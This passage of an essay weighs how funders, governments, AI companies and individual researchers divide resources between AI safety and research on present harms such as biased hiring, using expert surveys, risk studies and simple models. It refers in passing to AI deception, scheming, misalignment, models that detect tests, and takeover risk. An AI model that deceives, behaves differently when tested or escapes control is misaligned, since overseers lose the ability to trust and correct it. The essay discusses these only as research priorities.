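| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

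The top-ranked area's score is based on only three ratings of importance and four of tractability. If one of the three people who gave it a 5 for importance had given it a 4, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. If that person had given it a 3, it would have come last in the table. Nine people rated agent oversight, so its score is the best supported of the five. If one of them had given it a 4 for importance instead of a 5, its score would have fallen by only about half a point.

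O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the small numbers and call the results "directional". The broader pattern is more believable than the order of the top five. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities, and practical work on testing and monitoring generally ranked above theory.

Research on interactions between AI agents also ranked consistently high. This seems to conflict with Critch's forecast that multi-agent learning would not be neglected at all by 2030, but he was scoring the whole field, including work that mainly helps companies deploy more agents.

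The average scores are hard to compare across areas, and more respondents would not fix this. O'Brien and colleagues encouraged people to rate only areas they knew well, since few people understand all 105. As a result, different people rated different areas, and many rated their own. If specialists in weapons tests give everything they know a 5 and specialists in cryptography rate more strictly, weapons tests will score higher even if the two areas are equally good. The finding that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions is also less impressive than it sounds, because people who thought their field was a waste of money would probably have left it or ignored the invitation.

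A promise score is also a poor measure of how much more good one area does than another. An expert could strongly agree that two areas would each reduce the risk of severe harm, and so give both a 5, even if one would save 1,000 lives and the other might prevent extinction. Unlike the three-factor formula, the score also leaves out how much money an area already has. Some of the top-scoring areas were probably neglected, at least at universities, since tests for dangerous capabilities were among the rarest topics in Silva and Oduro's count.

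Experts rated tractability for a budget of $10 million. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, including ways to stop people from stealing models and attempts to work out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. O'Brien and colleagues think these need larger programmes lasting several years. A donor with $10 million should therefore take the low scores seriously, but they are not a reason for a government with $500 million to drop an area.

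Our graduate can't use the survey to decide between a safety project and her hiring audits. O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and research on social factors so that they could compare technical work on and around the model. That was a reasonable way to keep the survey manageable, but it means that the absence of such research from the top ten isn't evidence against it.

### Twenty-four risks and one word for catastrophe

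A much larger study, published in June 2026, covered both discrimination and loss of control. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

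Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
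|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | over 10% | 11% |
| Discrimination | over 5% | over 5% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI system itself. "Misalignment" means a system acts against human goals or values. The 17% figure for environmental harm appears in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

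With pragmatic safeguards, environmental harm is level with dangerous capabilities, and inequality is ahead of misalignment. The rows describe very different catastrophes, so it would be a mistake to use this table to argue for prioritizing social harms over safety research.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten kinds of harm that experts could consider, including financial loss, damage to the environment and loss of privacy. It counts a harm as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. If two million people who earn $50,000 a year each lose a year's pay, the loss is $100 billion. That would be terrible, but it isn't close to a million deaths. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so $100 billion is equivalent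 to 10,000 lives, and the financial threshold is about 100 times lower than the one for deaths. Human extinction also counts only as "catastrophic", although it would kill 8,000 times as many people as the threshold for deaths requires.

The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after pilot testers said it was too low, since some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Experts could therefore have called some catastrophes certain under the original threshold.

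Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete or collaborate to estimate the chances of future events, have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The figure for dangerous capabilities without new safeguards is at least 60 times higher. But one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so both results could be right. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also acknowledges that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than forecasters with good track records do, and that experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

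MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns that the risk categories overlap, so adding their probabilities together would count some outcomes twice. If an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, the same deaths could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Eighteen of the 24 risks scored at least 10% without new safeguards, but that doesn't mean a catastrophe is likely.

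How the researchers divided up the risks probably affected the order too. A category that covers more ways to cause a catastrophe will tend to get a higher probability, and "dangerous capabilities" combines a long list of abilities with three ways they could lead to disaster. Unfair discrimination and software that works less well for some groups are separate categories, although the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could go in either.

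As in the IAPS survey, experts mostly rated the risks they knew about. The environmental figures come from 34 people, while 125 claimed expertise in misalignment. So comparing rows of the table partly means comparing different groups' standards.

All 272 experts could pick their top three concerns from the full list, which produced a somewhat different order. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have noticed dangers outside their own specialities more easily, or cared about harms that the severity scale missed.

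### Averages that hide the difference

The same study also reports an average severity for each risk, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. This average includes harm short of catastrophe, which matters a great deal for discrimination. One expert gave discrimination without new safeguards a 70% chance of "substantial" harm and a 30% chance of "severe" harm, because biased systems were spreading through hiring, credit and health care. This answer would be zero on a chart of catastrophic risk, but its average severity is (0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 4) = 3.3, not far below the panel's 3.49 for dangerous capabilities.

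Unfortunately, the average makes a different mistake. A harm that kills fewer than 100 people scores 3, one that kills up to a million scores 4, and anything worse scores 5. The gaps between the scores are equal, but the gaps between the harms are nothing like equal. For example:

- Risk A will certainly kill 1,000 people, so it scores 4.
- Risk B has an even chance of killing two million people or causing only injuries. It scores 3.5, the average of 5 and 2.

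One risk can rank above another by average severity score even if the second kills a million people on average. In the Delphi study, the five highest-scoring risks all had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49. False information scored only 0.05 points below dangerous capabilities, but its probability of catastrophe was 12.8%, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. A funder who saw only the average severities would think these risks were nearly tied.

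### Important and cost-effective areas

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, tried to compare the importance of possible priorities in AI security with both the effort required and the work already under way, which none of the exercises so far has done. AI security includes protecting AI systems from theft and attack, and protecting people from attacks that use AI. They interviewed senior people in the field, then held a workshop where 14 participants from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities. Seven more experts judged how hard each one would be to carry out.

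Importance is the average rating. Cost-effectiveness sets importance against the effort needed and how far others are already doing the work. "Effort" includes organisational difficulty as well as money. These are the top five areas on each list:

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | A public collection of security tools and guidance |
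| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Permissions for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Managing the risks of AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how AI could attack the computers it runs on |

Only two areas, sharing information and managing the risks of agents, rank in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. The national strategy ranks first for importance but isn't among the ten most cost-effective areas, and the reverse is true of the collection of tools. This would make sense if importance and ease are largely unrelated. The strategy involves persuading a government to threaten a foreign power, which is much harder than putting together a good website of tools.

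This is also a reason to be cautious about the Delphi study, which measured something like the importance of the 24 risks but not how easy they would be to reduce. If experts had ranked research on those risks by cost-effectiveness, their list might have changed just as much.

Gekker and colleagues disclose several commercial interests. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and security assessments to AI laboratories and governments, and two of the three co-founded it and own shares. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The company could profit if people follow the recommendations, because specifications for red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance. Another member of the group co-founded a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. The research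 organisation RAND had independent reviewers check the methods and recommendations for bias.

The advice may still be right, since people who test AI systems for a living probably know which tests are missing. But with 14 people scoring, a few choices about whom to invite or how to word an option could change the order, and readers can't see which options were left out of the workshop. Results that agree with another panel's deserve more weight.

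Confidential computing means running a model on protected hardware, so that even someone with access to the computer can't easily copy the model. It came fourth for importance at the workshop but missed the list of cost-effective areas. The respondents to O'Brien and colleagues had also called it important, but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. The two panels had different organisers and answered different questions, so their agreement that it is valuable and hard is better evidence than either result alone.

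### A list that everyone could sign

Experts can also agree on priorities without ranking them. In May 2026, scientists, officials and people from AI companies met in Singapore to update a shared agenda for technical AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They grouped the work under four headings: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems after release, and helping society withstand failures. They identified some directions as especially urgent, such as tests that still work when a model detects them. But they didn't score the directions or say which to give up if money ran short.

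The agenda is easier to endorse than a ranking because a cybersecurity expert and a child-safety expert can both sign it without either admitting that the other's work matters more. It is useful for finding gaps, but it is a poor way to measure opportunity cost.

The agenda does contain one judgement that the rankings lack. For sexual images of children and fake nude pictures, it describes the science as fairly mature, and standards and adoption as the main obstacle. If that is right, another research paper might do little to help, even though the problem could be among the worst in the world. A campaigner who got every company to use the existing tools could do far more.

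The agenda's summary for policymakers has no heading for discrimination, though it has one for harm to chatbot users' mental health. This is partly because the organisers limited the agenda to general-purpose AI, which leaves out narrow systems such as the health-care algorithm, and excluded research on policy. As with the IAPS survey, a funder should check what the organisers meant to cover before treating an omission as a low score.

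### From risks to research

The Delphi researchers say they didn't ask which safeguards work or how easily each risk could be reduced. The two scenarios give some evidence, since experts thought pragmatic safeguards would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers from 16.6% to 7%. But those safeguards could be laws or agreements that need no new research, and each expert may have imagined a different set. The remaining risk is just as hard to interpret. If dangerous capabilities still carry a 12% risk even with pragmatic safeguards, researchers may not have found better safeguards yet, or there may be none to find.

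Environmental harm, for example, ranks among the highest of the 24 risks once safeguards are in place, but the best response may be to build cleaner power stations. A machine-learning graduate who chose to work on AI's energy use because of the ranking could easily do less good than an engineer who builds those power stations.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the facts. As an invented example, suppose faulty medical software has a 90% chance of killing 500 people, and an AI takeover has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion. Suppose also that $1 million of research would either halve the expected deaths from the software or lower the probability of the takeover by one in a billion.

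| Measure | Medical software | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 100 deaths | 90% | 1% |
| Chance of more than a million deaths | 0% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 450 | 80 million |
| Expected deaths prevented by $1 million of research | 225 | 8 |

The software ranks first if the threshold is 100 deaths and last if it is a million. The takeover risk is far greater in expected deaths, but work on the software is the better use of this $1 million. If the research instead lowered the probability of takeover by one in ten million, it would prevent 800 expected deaths and be the better use of the money. A funder can choose between the two only with figures like those in the last row, which neither the Delphi study nor the IAPS survey estimated.

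The choice of panel can have as large an effect. For example, if safety researchers give safety research a 5 and ethics research a 3, and ethics researchers do the opposite, a panel of 30 safety researchers and 10 ethics researchers will give safety an average of 4.5 and ethics 3.5. Swapping the numbers puts ethics ahead by the same margin. If the researchers rate only their own field, both fields get a 5, and the tie contains no information about which is more valuable. A panel with equal numbers from each side would give both fields a 4, which isn't evidence that they are equally valuable either.

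Better questions might help with this, but adding more experts wouldn't help much. An organiser could show the same mixed panel pairs of specific projects with equal budgets, such as a repeated hiring audit and a new way to detect deception in AI agents. Panellists would estimate what each project would change and explain why, instead of rating its field out of five. Some of their predictions could be checked within a year or two, such as whether a company fixes the product or whether another team can use the detector on a new model. The organiser could then give more weight to the panellists whose predictions had been accurate. They might still be wrong about extinction, but a funder would know whose judgement had been good on the questions that could be checked.

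## How funders, governments and AI companies divide their resources

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives more to AI safety than any other private funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

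Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, pledged $500 million over five years to make sure that people have "a stake in the future" of AI. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, announced the pledge in October 2025.

### What each funder is trying to achieve

Coefficient says it wants to make progress on the most important and neglected problems. Its staff look for projects, urge organisations they trust to ask for more funding, and sometimes help create an organisation they think should exist. In 2026 they approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Just 12 days after first discussing the idea, they also approved $10 million towards an institute that would get top mathematicians to work on safety.

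Humanity AI cares more about who makes the decisions. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) asks for projects in which the people most affected by AI set the goals and lead the work. Director Beth Goldberg wants to see what a better future looks like "with AI or without it", according to a Humanity AI press release (2026).

| | Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants | Humanity AI's open call |
|---|---|---|
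| Aim | Lower the risk of catastrophe | Give communities power over how AI is built, governed and used |
| Who sets the agenda | Mostly Coefficient's staff | Workers, teachers, students and artists |
| Largest grant | $160 million | $1 million |
| Research without community action | Eligible | Not eligible |

If three experts working alone could halve the risk of a takeover, Coefficient should gladly pay them, but Humanity AI would have little reason to, because nobody else would have gained a say. So it would be unfair to judge Humanity AI only by the harm it prevents, although a donor who cares mainly about preventing harm can still give elsewhere.

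The graduate's hiring audits might not qualify for either call. Humanity AI's call excludes projects that are primarily research, so she would need to plan the audits with a workers' organisation that intended to act on them. In its call for new AI safety organisations, Coefficient automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks. She might do better applying directly to one of the ten foundations, since they will distribute much of the $500 million through their own programmes.

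Little of that money had gone through the joint fund by the autumn of 2026. Humanity AI announced its first $18 million in pooled grants in May. According to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), $10 million was for the open call, which did not begin until September. The other $8 million included $500,000 each for research groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, and for a journalism centre and an art and technology project.

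Other donors also fund work on AI's role in people's present lives. Coefficient itself offered $10 million to $30 million for projects on health and economic outcomes in a world changed by AI, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits to explore how AI could help them. That exploration may well be useful, but it is not research on harm.

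### Whether safety is still neglected

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 private funders of AI safety. Together they gave about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. These figures are rough, but they imply about a two hundredfold increase from 2017 to 2026.

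The 2026 total is probably too high. It counts some money twice because funders give to each other, and it includes multi-year commitments, such as more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years. It also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its recipients by November.

But it leaves out university salaries, government programmes and the companies' own laboratories, which may spend more than all the donors. Gan cites a report by Anthropic that safety work used about 6% of the company's research computing power in one week of 2026. A company that spent $10 billion a year on research computing and devoted 6% of that to safety would spend $600 million on safety, more than the 13 funders gave in 2025.

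Money for present harms is harder to count. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year and the OpenAI Foundation's local grants add $50 million, together less than a tenth of the safety total. But banks also pay to prevent fraud, employers pay for hiring audits, and regulators and courts deal with discrimination. Hardly anyone outside philanthropy, the AI companies and a few governments pays for work on controlling a superintelligence.

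So private donors, at least, no longer neglect safety compared with research on present harms, but that doesn't necessarily make safety the worse choice. In the earlier invented example, the next $1 million saved 20 times as many expected lives in safety as in near-term work. Suppose safety received another $1.85 billion and near-term work another $100 million, without solving either problem. By the same formula, the next $1 million would save about 7,900 expected lives in safety and 550 in near-term work, which is still about 14 times as many. Anyone who thought the original comparison was close has reason to revisit it.

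Money may also no longer be the main shortage. EA Funds, which runs funds for individual donors, started a new fund in August 2026 because it expected more money to arrive than existing safety organisations could use. The new fund mostly makes small grants to people who are starting something, since a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. Coefficient reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its own staff time limits what it can do. If they are right, AI safety could still lack capable researchers and founders even when another dollar adds little.

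### Why a funder may spread its money

A funder who thinks one field is best could give it all of their money. Coefficient takes the argument for doing so seriously, because philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors.

Diminishing returns are the simplest reason to spread money anyway. Suppose a funder with a budget of 1 gives a share x to safety and the rest to present harms, and has a probability p that safety is what matters and 1 − p that present harms are. With the logarithmic returns described earlier and equal stakes, it should maximise

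p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x).

The best choice is x = p, so a funder who is 70% confident in safety should give it 70% of the money.

Unequal stakes change this drastically. Suppose the funder is only 30% confident that safety is what matters, but thinks 100 times as much is at stake if it is. The weights are then 0.3 × 100 = 30 for safety and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for present harms, so safety should get 98% of the money. A funder who accepts such a large difference in stakes therefore has little reason to fund anything else based on diminishing returns alone.

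Donors also have to account for what others spend. With $1.85 billion for safety and $150 million for present harms, safety already has about 92% of the total. A small donor who thinks safety's share should be 70% should give only to present harms, and one who thinks it should be 98% should give only to safety. Large funders have more reason to spread their money because they can use up a field's best opportunities on their own. Open Philanthropy gave this reason in 2016, when it thought it could transform several causes and that returns would diminish rapidly if it concentrated on one.

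Coefficient Giving now relies more on a philosophical argument. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews, or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. One favours measurable gains in health and income, often for very poor people. The other three focus on global catastrophes, scientific progress and animal welfare. Coefficient doubts that these views can be compared on a common scale, so it divides money largely according to how credible it finds each one. It accepts that this will not maximise good by any single standard.

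That avoids the 98% result, because nobody can say that one worldview has 100 times as much at stake as another. But someone has to decide how credible each worldview is, and Coefficient doesn't claim to have a formula for that.

Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed budgets for each worldview cause another problem, because they lead a funder to value the same things differently from year to year. In an invented example, a funder gives $10 million to each of two fields every year.

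| | Good done by the last $1 million for present harms | Good done by the last $1 million for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Year 2 | 5 | 10 |

If the funder moves $1 million from safety to present harms in the first year and does the reverse in the second, work on present harms produces 10 more units of good in the first year and 5 fewer in the second, a net gain of 5. Safety also gains 5, and each field still gets $20 million over the two years. The result is better under both worldviews, so the funder can't defend the fixed budgets by saying that the two kinds of good can't be compared. Sempere acknowledges that Open Philanthropy's real method was probably more sophisticated. A funder can avoid the problem by letting the managers of each budget save money or trade with each other.

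Spreading money across fields also lets Coefficient expand an existing programme if its views change, and lets staff in one field learn from those in another.

Funders also don't know when advanced AI will arrive. Coefficient has one team that works out what to do if it arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. Suppose a quick project would do 10 units of good in any case, and a slow one would do 30 if there are more than five years left and none otherwise. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of having that long should prefer the slow project, which would do 12 units of good on average. But a funder with $1 billion will run out of excellent slow projects and should then start paying for quick ones.

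### Backing more than the leading programme

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argues that scientists who each choose the most promising method can make a bad choice as a group. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They all agree that X-ray images are more likely to work than building models, so they all use X-rays. The X-rays never reveal the structure, and nobody has tried building models.

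In Kitcher's simplest version, n people using a method succeed with probability

p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ),

where p is the method's chance with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly extra people help. He assumes that at most one of the two methods can work. If N people are available, the best number to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

For example, let p₁ be 0.5, p₂ be 0.3 and k be 0.05. A community of 100 should put 55 people on the better method and 45 on the other, which gives a 74% chance of success. If all 100 choose the better method, the chance is 50%. But a community of ten should put everyone on the better method, because even the tenth person adds more there than they would on the other method.

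Kitcher suggests that ambition can produce a good division without anyone planning it. If the scientists care only about a prize, and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, they will leave a crowded method for a less crowded one. In this example they end up split 66 to 34, and the group's chance of success is 73%, close to the best possible.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens makes a related argument that giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first helps divide scientists among research programmes in a way that benefits society. A scientist who joins a popular programme may add little to its chance of success, so joining a less promising programme can offer a better reward. Under this rule, most scientists still join the leading programme, which is where most of them should be.

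These arguments assume that scientists know a lot about each other. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg 2011) simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easier and a harder project by asking where their own work would add most. When everyone could see everyone else's choice, they divided themselves well between the projects. When each could see only those nearby, too many chose the easier project, and when they could see very few others, nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists who disagreed about the projects' difficulty also divided themselves badly, though usually less so.

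Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people use them. Even well-informed researchers may then all stay with the popular method, because one person who switches alone gains nothing. Kitcher thinks the head of a laboratory can solve this by moving a whole group at once. A large grant to a new organisation can do the same, provided the funder has picked a method worth trying.

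Sometimes everybody should back the favourite. Kitcher compares doing so at once with dividing people between two theories until one proves itself. Let u₁ be the value of having backed the true theory from the start, with an equal loss for having backed the false one, and let u₂ be the smaller value of settling the question later. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and a true theory given enough people has a probability p of proving itself, dividing is better when

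p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

If two theories have probabilities of 55% and 45%, and there is a 50% chance of proof, a later answer needs to be worth only a fifth as much as backing the right theory immediately. But if AI is about to become dangerous, a later answer may be worth almost nothing, and researchers should concentrate on the best plan they have.

Kitcher's argument supports variety within safety research more than it supports a split between safety and ethics. Interpretability and scalable oversight are different ways to reach the same goal, controlling an AI system, much like the two methods in his example of the chemists. Making a hiring process fair is a separate goal, and Kitcher says that dividing people between fields is a further problem that he doesn't solve. He also assumes that everyone will recognise a correct answer, which is doubtful for a method of controlling a superintelligence.

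Some safety funders let several people choose grants separately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), for example, gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for fast grants, so an unusual project needs to persuade only one of them. But the 13 funders on Manifund's list are less independent than they look. Moskovitz, whose money pays for most of Coefficient's grants, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round and helps pay for another fund on the list.

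### Governments

Viola (2015) points out in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions inside and outside science also shape how researchers divide their work. Governments are the most obvious example, and in 2025 the British and American governments both changed their priorities for AI research.

| Body | Change in 2025 | What it dropped | What it kept or added |
|---|---|---|---|
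| UK AI Safety Institute | Became the AI Security Institute in February | A focus on bias and freedom of speech | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse |
| US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June | "Safety" in its name; "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" in its instructions to partners | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers; assessments of foreign AI |
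| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | Cancelled more than a thousand grants in the spring | Many projects on diversity and on misinformation | AI research in general |

The UK's AI Security Institute kept working on loss of control after its change of name. Manifund reports that the institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million with backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The change mainly reduced research on bias, but the institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which includes fraud, as clear a present harm as biased hiring.

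The American changes were similar. In March, NIST had removed the references to fairness and responsibility and asked its partners to work on "reducing ideological bias" instead. By late 2026, its renamed centre was helping with AI Forge, a programme that the NSF runs with the defence research agency DARPA. AI Forge pays universities to study interpretability, control and robustness, with one-year awards of about $1.5 million. Safety researchers could leave the word "safety" out of their applications and do much the same work, but researchers who studied discrimination would have found it much harder to continue theirs by changing the wording.

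Most of the cancelled NSF grants had nothing to do with AI, and courts later restored some of them. But the cancellations show the risk of a field depending on one funder. They made research on misinformation and discrimination more neglected, so a private funder could achieve a lot per dollar by paying a team to finish a half-completed study.

Researchers who lose fairness grants won't necessarily move into safety research. Kyle Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how much it costs to change what medical scientists work on. *The elasticity of science* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) reports that even a fairly small change of direction required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Computer scientists may cost less to move than scientists who rely on specialised laboratory equipment. Still, a government that wants more safety research will probably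 do better to fund newcomers than to cut funding for people who already study something else.

### Computing power inside an AI company

In Gan's model, an AI company starts by giving 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. In 18 months its AI goes from automating the work of programmers to outperforming the best human experts. The model starts from a 75% chance that people lose control of the AI during that time, an assumption that comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

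Suppose the company moves computing power from customers to safety work until safety has about 15% of the total and customers have 35%. Customers would lose 11.5% of their services over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the company does more of the safety work early, when the results can protect against more of the danger, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% for the same loss of services. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

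The company could also take the computing power from capability research. Halving that research's computing power would lengthen the 18-month period by only about four months, because progress in the model depends on the square root of computing power. The table shows what the company would give up by allocating another percentage point to safety once safety has 15%. Hazard is the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe over the whole period.

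| Where the extra point comes from | Services customers lose | Cut in hazard | Cut for each 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.3% | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the computing power it frees | 2.1% | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 1.2% | 0.041 | 0.035 |

Taking the percentage point of computing power from capability research cuts the hazard by a quarter more than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time. But if customers could use all the computing power that capability research eventually frees, they would lose so much from the delay that taking the point from them now is better.

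The answer also depends on how much the company spends on capability research. Gan calculates that if capability research takes more than about 64% of spending on computing power, it is the better source even when customers could use everything it frees. Anthropic's accounts suggest that paying customers get at most 27% to 38% of this spending. The remainder, at least 62% to 73%, also includes safety research and internal use, so capability research's share could be above or below 64%.

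The large benefit depends on assuming that safety research works well. Gan set its effectiveness so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Even then, doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth, partly because half the learning would happen without dedicated computing power. If safety research were a tenth as effective, slowing capability research would add more danger than it removed, since people would spend longer with risky systems and learn little in the extra time.

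Companies can also change their minds after committing resources to safety research. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. It disbanded the team responsible for this work less than a year later.

Research on present harms isn't one of the three uses in Gan's model. If a company cut its safety research, the computing power would most likely go to customers or to more capable models, and the cut wouldn't help the company hire auditors.

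## How one researcher can choose

A foundation that thinks safety research is the best use of its money can hire people who are already good at it. A researcher who agrees has only her own training, and she may be mediocre at safety research but excellent at the work the foundation ranks second. She also can't work in as many fields as a large funder can support.

### Comparative advantage and personal fit

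80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example of two people who could each do research or outreach. The table shows how much good each would do.

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If both jobs have room for everyone, Carlie and Dave should both do outreach. But if a second person in either job would add nothing, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8 units, because the reverse gives 6. Research is Dave's comparative advantage even though he is bad at it, because he gives up 3 units by doing it and Carlie would give up 5.

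Personal fit is how productive a person is in a job compared with the other people likely to take it. Dave should take the outreach job, even though research fits him better, because he is 57% as productive as Carlie in outreach and only 50% as productive in research.

This works only if people respond to each other's choices. If Dave will do outreach whatever happens, Carlie should do research, where she adds 2 units. 80,000 Hours thinks people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money, do respond to each other to some degree. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety probably do so much less, since most papers in each field don't refer to the other. So a fairness researcher choosing between the fields should mostly ask what she would add, given what everyone else is likely to do. Comparative advantage is more useful inside a team that needs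 both an auditor and an interpretability researcher.

### Who would do the work otherwise

If a graduate could do 14 units of good in a safety post and the next applicant would have done 12, simple subtraction puts the graduate's contribution at 2. This calculation leaves out what the other applicant does instead. In a 2012 thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd calls the calculation the "Simple Analysis" of replaceability and argues that taking a job sets off a chain of replacements.

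Suppose the disappointed applicant takes a second safety post and does 9 units of good there. This displaces someone who would have done 6 and who now leaves for a job that makes no difference. The graduate has added 2 units in the first post and 3 in the second, so her total contribution is 5. That is still less than the 10 from her hiring audits, if nobody else would do those.

80,000 Hours popularised reasoning about replaceability and later played it down. Its 2015 article *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* warns against concluding, without a detailed analysis, that a job has little impact because someone else would do it. The article also points out that someone who fits a job well probably isn't easy to replace.

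An employer can supply some of the missing numbers. 80,000 Hours suggests asking how much the next-best candidate would achieve and what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job. An applicant can also ask how large an annual donation the employer would accept in place of hiring her. The answers are better than a guess about a whole field, but they will be rough, and an employer who wants to hire her has a reason to flatter her.

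### What the two communities advise

80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* recommends treating the decision like an experiment. A person ranks her options, lists what could change the ranking, and then tries increasingly long tests until the ranking stops changing. She reads for two to five hours, talks to people in the field for up to 20 hours, does a project of one to four weeks, and only then commits to an internship or a degree.

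She should also look beyond research jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* reports that some of the most promising jobs in training people and building organisations are hard to fill because many qualified people go into direct safety work. A professor who has supervised students for a decade might be much harder to replace in one of those jobs than in a laboratory.

Advice from AI ethics tends to focus on which questions to study, and with whom. Birhane and colleagues start by asking who AI is hurting, and they want more research done with those people. 80,000 Hours starts by asking where one more person would do the most good, whoever benefits.

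The two approaches also suit different kinds of tests. Four weeks is long enough to find out whether someone enjoys training models, but too short to try out community research, because people who have told her about losing their jobs may reasonably feel used when she moves on to her next experiment. But both approaches probably give her reason not to write another abstract paper on fairness, since that topic is crowded and such papers rarely involve anyone affected.

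### Ten years in fairness research

Suppose a researcher who has worked on fairness for ten years is deciding whether to spend the next ten on safety instead. In this invented example, she does 12 units of good a year now and would do 20 a year in safety, after two years of retraining in which she produces nothing. Counting only her own output, she should move, because eight years at 20 units is 160 and ten years at 12 is 120.

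If she leaves, however, a less experienced successor will take over her fairness work and do 7 units a year. If she stays, another candidate will take the safety post and do 14. So she adds 6 units a year by moving and 5 by staying. The gain from moving is

(10 − 2) × (20 − 14) − 10 × (12 − 7) = 48 − 50 = −2.

Staying is now only slightly better than moving. The next table changes one input at a time, and its last column gives the gain from moving at each end of that input's range.

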